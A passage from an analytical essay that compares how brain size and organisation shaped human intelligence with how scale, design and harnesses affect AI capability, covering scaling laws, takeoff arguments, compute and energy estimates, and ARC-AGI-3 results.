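| Training tokens | 10 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Loss due to limited parameters | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 3.10 | 2.02 |
| Total after tripling the parameters | 2.85 | 2.00 |
| Fall in total loss | 8% | 1% |

For the small model, the newer formula predicts the same 8% fall as Kaplan's. But removing a third of the parameter term hardly changes the large model's total loss, because most of that loss is irreducible.

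Both formulas are now out of date, and neither is a law of nature. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit and found that the fit disagreed with the Hoffmann team's two other methods of estimating the best model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan's team, unlike Hoffmann's, left the layers that turn tokens into numbers out of its parameter count.

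They also recommended different ways to use compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan recommended 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, while Hoffmann recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. A smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one, as Chinchilla did against Gopher, which was four times its size and used the same compute. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), switching from Kaplan's recommendation to Hoffmann's was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model.

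### What the formulas imply for a threefold larger brain

If a brain's neurons or synapses worked like parameters, tripling them would improve prediction only modestly. This fits poorly with the view that brain size alone explains human intelligence. It fits better with Cannell's view, because a longer childhood and a shared culture add data to the extra parameters of a larger brain. By the refitted exponent, ten times the data cuts the data term by 56%, while tripling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 32%.

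A small fall in error can still greatly improve what a system can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. With a 5% chance of error at each step, the task succeeds 0.6% of the time. Cutting the error rate by 8% raises this to 0.9%, and cutting it by 31% raises it to 3%, five times the original rate. Loss isn't the same as the chance of a mistake, so this is only an illustration. Cantlon and Piantadosi's model has a similar effect, in which one more item of memory can make a new pattern visible.

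A deeper problem is that the formulas may not apply to brains at all. Cannell has argued from Chinchilla's results that the human brain is already too big for a lifetime's data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which was 20 for Chinchilla, stays nearly constant because the exponents for parameters and tokens are about equal. Yudkowsky's round figure for the brain is 10¹⁴ synapses. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or two million per second for 32 years.

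Nobody knows how to convert a second of seeing and hearing into tokens, and the choice of conversion could change the answer by several orders of magnitude. The ratio also describes the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute, so it doesn't imply that extra neurons stop helping when data is limited.

People and language models also learn differently. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. Careful choice of what to study probably doesn't explain this, since children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a game almost at random, as Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. If brains get more from each example, the exponent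 for brain size could be quite different from the one for parameters.

Larger networks predict better, and among monkeys and apes larger brains tend to go with better test scores, so the premise that networks gain from size "in a similar way" holds for the direction of the effect. It has not been shown to hold for the amount. No one has measured a scaling exponent for brains to compare with Kaplan's or Hoffmann's, because no one can enlarge a brain while keeping its design and experience the same.

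### What evolution was selecting for

The gap between humans and apes might mislead AI forecasters even if brain size caused all of it. In a 2018 essay on how fast AI might develop, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop it, and that hominins improved quickly once selection began to favour the relevant abilities.

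AI developers, by contrast, continually try to make their systems useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise more steadily, without a sudden leap. An AI system at the "chimpanzee" stage would already do a good deal of valuable work, because its developers would have built it to do so.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo recasts the argument in terms of accumulating culture, since nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people know. He asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. Some such changes probably existed, since humans evolved from similar apes in a few million years. The implications for AI depend on whether developers would take as long as evolution took to find the equivalent changes. Developers seem likely to find them sooner because they are looking for them, but they can only improve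 what they know how to measure.

Christiano's argument is compatible with the scale argument's conclusion that more hardware could produce more intelligence, but it undermines the stronger claim that a threefold increase should bring a leap like the one from apes to humans. If he is right, part of that leap came from a change in what selection favoured, so there would be no reason to expect the same leap from a larger model trained for the same purpose as the last one.

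Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to think that AI training won't repeat the pattern. Evolution shaped how brains learn, but each animal had to start from scratch, and most of what it learned was lost when it died. Once hominins could pass on what they had learned, progress sped up enormously. AI training doesn't throw away nearly everything learned at each step, so it can't speed up suddenly by ending a comparable loss. This supports Cannell's view that the human gain from culture was a one-off.

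### Why intelligent observers always find that intelligence evolved

Several writers have made a broader argument from evolution, that since a blind process produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom reply that this overlooks an *observation selection effect*: observers will find that intelligence arose on their own planet, however unlikely it was.

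The step from ape-level to human-level intelligence happened on Earth, but that isn't evidence that it was easy or hard. Whether the step happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who is able to ask about it lives on a planet where it happened. Shulman and Bostrom look instead for evidence in the timing of evolution and in abilities that arose more than once.

In a set of slides on the same problem, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. Since their intelligence evolved separately, it seems fairly easy for animals to reach their level of intelligence from such an ancestor. He then lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence may also be easy to evolve, the step to it from the level of a chimpanzee or crow may be hard, or the ancestor may by luck have had a type of brain that was easy to extend.

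That last possibility matters most for the comparison with AI. Even if anatomists proved that growth alone turned an ape's brain into a human one, they would have shown only that growth was enough for that design, which might be a rare one. Today's artificial networks might not have a design that can grow in the same way. The selection effect makes it riskier to generalise from the anatomical findings, though it doesn't change the findings themselves.

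### Sutskever's graph of brains and bodies

In December 2024, Sutskever used hominin brains to suggest a different lesson. He was speaking at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, about the end of *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He argued that computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (RNZ, 2024), so the field would need to find something else to scale.

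Sutskever's talk, *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks: what a decade* (2024), included a graph he had found through Google of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Mammals in general lay along one line, and he described non-human primates as "basically the same thing". The hominins, including Neanderthals and perhaps *Homo habilis*, had "a different slope". He took this as a precedent for biology finding a different kind of scaling, and added that what AI researchers had scaled so far was only the first thing they had learned to scale. *An observation on self play*, a commentary on the talk, describes the hominin line as steeper and suggests that this reflects something qualitatively different about human evolution.

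If body mass doubled in a lineage while brain mass tripled, the slope would be log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6, compared with the traditional exponents of 0.67 or 0.75 for mammals. The steeper line on the graph therefore means that hominins evolved more brain for each kilogram of body than the mammalian pattern predicts. Other evidence supports this, although a few closely related hominins are far from independent data points.

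But neither axis measures ability. A scaling law for language models relates resources to performance, whereas this graph relates one mass to another. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a graph of model size against the size of the building that houses the computers. A steeper line would show that developers were fitting larger models into each building, but not that the models performed better or that each parameter contributed more.

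For the same reason, the graph can't distinguish between scale and organisation as explanations of human ability. Two imaginary hominins could each have a 60 kg body and a 1,300 g brain, one with an ape's brain enlarged by the ordinary primate rules and the other with new connections and slower synapses. They would occupy the same point on the graph, even if only one of them could talk. Separating the two explanations would require a graph of some measure of ability against brain size, with enough species to show whether humans lie above the line.

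Sutskever may have meant only that a scaling relationship can change, and the graph is a reasonable example of that. In an earlier talk at the same conference, in 2017, he had suggested a cause for the change. According to *An observation on self play*, he proposed that hominins' main rivals had become other hominins, so being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours was always an advantage. He compared this to *self-play*, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. Social competition might well explain why brains grew, but it favours better-organised brains as much as larger ones.

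The 2024 talk also relied on a more doubtful comparison with brains. Sutskever recalled an argument from ten years earlier that, if artificial and biological neurons are similar enough, a ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second, because neurons are slow and can complete only a few steps in that time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that he assumes the two kinds of neuron are equivalent. The long, partly separate dendrites of human neurons support this objection, since they may let a single neuron do the work of a small network. In that case, ten layers would be too few, though a deeper network might still succeed.

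By the time Patel interviewed him, Sutskever was emphasising new methods more than size. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

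## What scale, design and power have done for AI systems

AI developers can enlarge a network while keeping its design the same, give two designs the same amount of compute, or change only the software around a finished network. This makes AI useful for testing how scale and design work together, though results from artificial networks may not hold for brains.

### A brain beside a model

A synapse is the closest thing in a brain to a parameter, since both affect how strongly one unit influences another. *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses. That is about 1,400 to 14,000 times Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, but even a model with 10 trillion parameters would have only 1–10% as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

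Comparing computation gives the opposite result. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) would be enough to match a brain's abilities. If each neuron fires 0.1–1 times a second, 10¹³–10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1–100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each spike gives 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at that rate a 30-year-old's brain has done the work of about 10²⁴ FLOP.

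Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. Grok 4 is a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and in September 2025 it was the largest model by training compute, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The estimate relies partly on vague public statements by xAI, but the figure for the brain is far more uncertain:

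| FLOP per second assumed for a brain | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compute ÷ brain total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. Basing the estimate on a deep network that imitates a single neuron in detail could give a figure that high. The partly separate compartments in human dendrites are a reason to take that figure seriously, but such a network may do far more arithmetic than the neuron's function requires.

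The units also aren't equivalent, because brains don't work by doing arithmetic on stored numbers. Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough to do what a brain does. He compares this to asking how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, which can be answered even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to. The reverse comparison gives an absurd result. A person multiplying long numbers by hand completes much less than one operation a second, which would make a brain slower than a pocket calculator.

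The two totals also cover different things. The brain's total covers thirty years of activity, including walking, seeing and breathing as well as learning, while Grok 4's covers only its training. Neither total includes the process that produced the design, which was evolution for the brain and earlier researchers' experiments for Grok 4.

Even so, the comparison suggests that a brain is a larger network than a language model but learns from much less computation. If the true figure is 10¹⁷ or lower, a shortage of training compute can't explain why Grok 4 was worse than people at some tasks, so the explanation would have to be its design, size or data. Carlsmith stresses that his figure assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create.

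### How much of the progress comes from design

A new model can be more capable because its developers used more compute or because a better design got more out of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then related capability C to training compute F:

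C = k·ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the design, which includes the training data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168.

Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.30 a year. If C stays the same, that rise lets ln F fall by 0.30 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.8. Since e^1.8 is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

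The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply a four- to fivefold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. When they followed the models with the best design at each date instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

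Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better design accounts for a little over half of that by the central estimate. But design could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or roughly a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. This range is too wide to tell whether scale or design mattered more, though it makes it unlikely that either contributed almost nothing.

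Ho and colleagues also found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They link this to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. That would be a change in design, although the acceleration began some months before the first of these models appeared. In simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time.

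### Designs that pay off only at scale

These estimates assume that a better design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A better design might instead make errors fall faster as compute grows, so that its advantage keeps widening. *Algorithmic progress in language models* judged this effect negligible, because the scaling exponents changed very little in its statistical fits to past models.

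Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, disagree. They tried to explain the earlier paper's estimate that better designs made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. They multiplied the separate gains and predicted that a modern model would be about 22 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times, but the earlier estimate is nearly 300 times larger.

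They then trained an older and a newer design at a range of sizes. The older design, called an LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The newer one, the transformer, can directly compare tokens that are far apart. To reach a fairly easy error level, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives these gains:

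| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms, and these two account for 88% of the total. The total differs from the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data could explain some of that difference.

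The widening gap between the designs is good evidence, because the experiments varied design and compute separately. The two are hard to separate in historical data, because newer designs also tended to get more compute. The figure of 352 is much weaker. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, and a small error in the exponent would change the result a lot. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers.

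*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version of the idea:

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, then adds nothing until someone supplies more compute. The same paper suggests another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have looked for designs that suit large models *because* they expected compute to keep growing. In that case, a shortage of compute might lead them to find designs that work better at small scale, and progress would slow less than the historical pattern implies.

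If brains resemble artificial networks in this respect, it may be impossible to say how much of human ability is due to brain size and how much to organisation. A change in wiring or development could have a much greater effect in a large brain than in a small one. The macaques with the human gene *SRGAP2C*, for instance, could show only what the gene does in a macaque-sized brain. Yudkowsky's view that hardware and design multiply each other's value fits these results better than either simple argument.

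### A better model from less compute

Until 2025, each whole-number version of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

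Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes the reduction to *post-training*, the further training that follows pre-training on text. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In 2024, researchers found new post-training methods for reasoning models that made it possible to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

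GPT-5 is a clear counterexample to the claim that a better model always needs more training compute, but it is weaker evidence that scale had stopped helping. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute while competitors were releasing better coding models. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to apply the methods at a larger scale.

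The new methods were partly a way of scaling post-training instead of pre-training. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because post-training had started so small. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, so Epoch AI thought the growth could continue for little more than a year.

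Finding better designs also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 to run experiments rather than to train final models or serve customers. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less. Evolution also tries out designs, but in living animals that each have to feed themselves.

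### One network in two setups

Design can also matter after training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. An AI model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it each new screen and sends back its moves. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people.

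OpenAI was surprised when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out each game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

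OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later also found a large effect with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

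ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of games that developers can't see in advance. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
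|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

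The parameters were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the information that reached the network at each move. A system's ability therefore depends on how its parts pass information to each other as well as on its network's size. Cantlon and Piantadosi's information capacity likewise depends partly on how much information passes between a mind's systems.

The comparison is limited as evidence about organisation because OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and the Standard harness takes that reasoning away. A person who could remember only what they had written down would also do poorly on a test, but that wouldn't show that a better memory would help an ape as much. The effect also depends on the network. In the Standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so OpenAI's changes to the newer model raised its score more than the adapter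 did. Without published details of size and training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that gain came from scale.

### From foraging to power stations

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which must come from food. By November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with about 946 MW, as much power as 47 million brains use. Microsoft plans a site of about 2,263 MW for 2028.

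Dividing a data centre's power by a brain's gives a poor measure of their relative efficiency. The data-centre figures are for the power the hardware can draw, not how much it uses at a given moment. A data centre can also run many jobs at once, so 946 MW is not the power of one artificial mind. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The energy used to train a single model is easier to compare with what a brain uses over a lifetime of learning. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. Epoch roughly doubles that power to include other hardware, such as networking switches, and adds 20% for cooling and power conversion. If the average draw was three-quarters of the maximum, training used about 310 GWh. A brain uses about 5.3 MWh in 30 years, so training Grok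 4 took about as much energy as 59,000 brains use in that time.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Carlsmith estimates, it gets about 110 times as much computation from each joule as Grok 4's training did. Across his wider range of 10¹³–10¹⁷, the ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 11,000. Brains may therefore be extremely efficient, but such comparisons look precise mostly because they use a single number for the brain.

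A brain learns and works at the same time on the same energy supply. People can't copy what one brain has learned into another, but developers can train a model once and then run any number of copies. If Grok 4 gave a hundred billion answers, the energy used to train it would come to about 3 watt-hours per answer, which a brain uses in nine minutes. Generating each answer also takes energy, and it uses chips that developers could otherwise use to train new models.

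AI systems therefore avoid several limits on brains. A model doesn't have to find enough food in eight hours a day, grow slowly through childhood or start learning from nothing in each generation. Its developers can connect more chips without needing a single body to carry and power them all. They can also keep an unprofitable model for years while they look for a use for it, whereas selection would tend to remove neurons that didn't bring enough benefit to justify the energy they used.

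Other limits on large brains also apply to AI systems, in a different form. The extra power for hardware that connects and supports the chips resembles the burden of long axons in a large brain, because a bigger system has to move more information over greater distances. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and removing it takes more power and often water. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million litres of water, including the water needed to generate the electricity.

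For AI developers, money is the limit that most resembles an animal's food supply. Grok 4's training cost about $490 million, but at Epoch AI's prices of 8–20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounted for only $25–62 million, and chips cost much more. Human thinking is also expensive for reasons other than energy. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses, while the same amount of energy as their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A developer can still run short of power before money, because a site may have to wait for a grid connection or new generators.

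### Whether more scale will be enough

Developers are investing as if more scale will keep improving AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

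This spending shows that companies expect more compute to be worth its price. It doesn't show how much ability each extra chip adds, just as brain growth in hominins doesn't show how much ability each extra neuron added. A company might buy more chips because it wants to serve more customers with the same model, or because a small lead over its rivals brings in a lot of revenue.

The stronger argument for scale is that better designs seem to need it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains from the best new designs grow with compute and may be too small to notice in experiments that use little of it. Developers who stopped scaling would then lose some of the benefit of past discoveries and miss some future ones. This supports scaling together with new designs, but it doesn't show that today's design can reach human-level intelligence through scale alone.

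Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works to plan and act in it as people and animals do. If he is right, making a language model larger would improve its language without giving it that understanding.

Astra's results count against a broad version of this argument. According to ARC Prize, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. LeCun's argument is mainly about the physical world, and games played on a grid of coloured squares barely test a system's understanding of it.

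Ordinary work is a harder test. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. This result is evidence that high test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is, but it comes from one small research organisation and can't show whether the models lack scale, a better design or just information that a new employee would pick up in the first few weeks.

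It is also unclear what counts as the present design. Transformers date from 2017, but developers have since changed how they train the models, how long the models reason and what the models can carry forward from earlier steps. If a future system containing a transformer reaches human-level intelligence, supporters of scale and sceptics could disagree about whether to credit its size or everything around the transformer. A fairer test would be to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, run them in the same harness and see whether the shortfall on real work shrinks steadily as size increases. Developers may already have such results, but they rarely publish them for their largest models.
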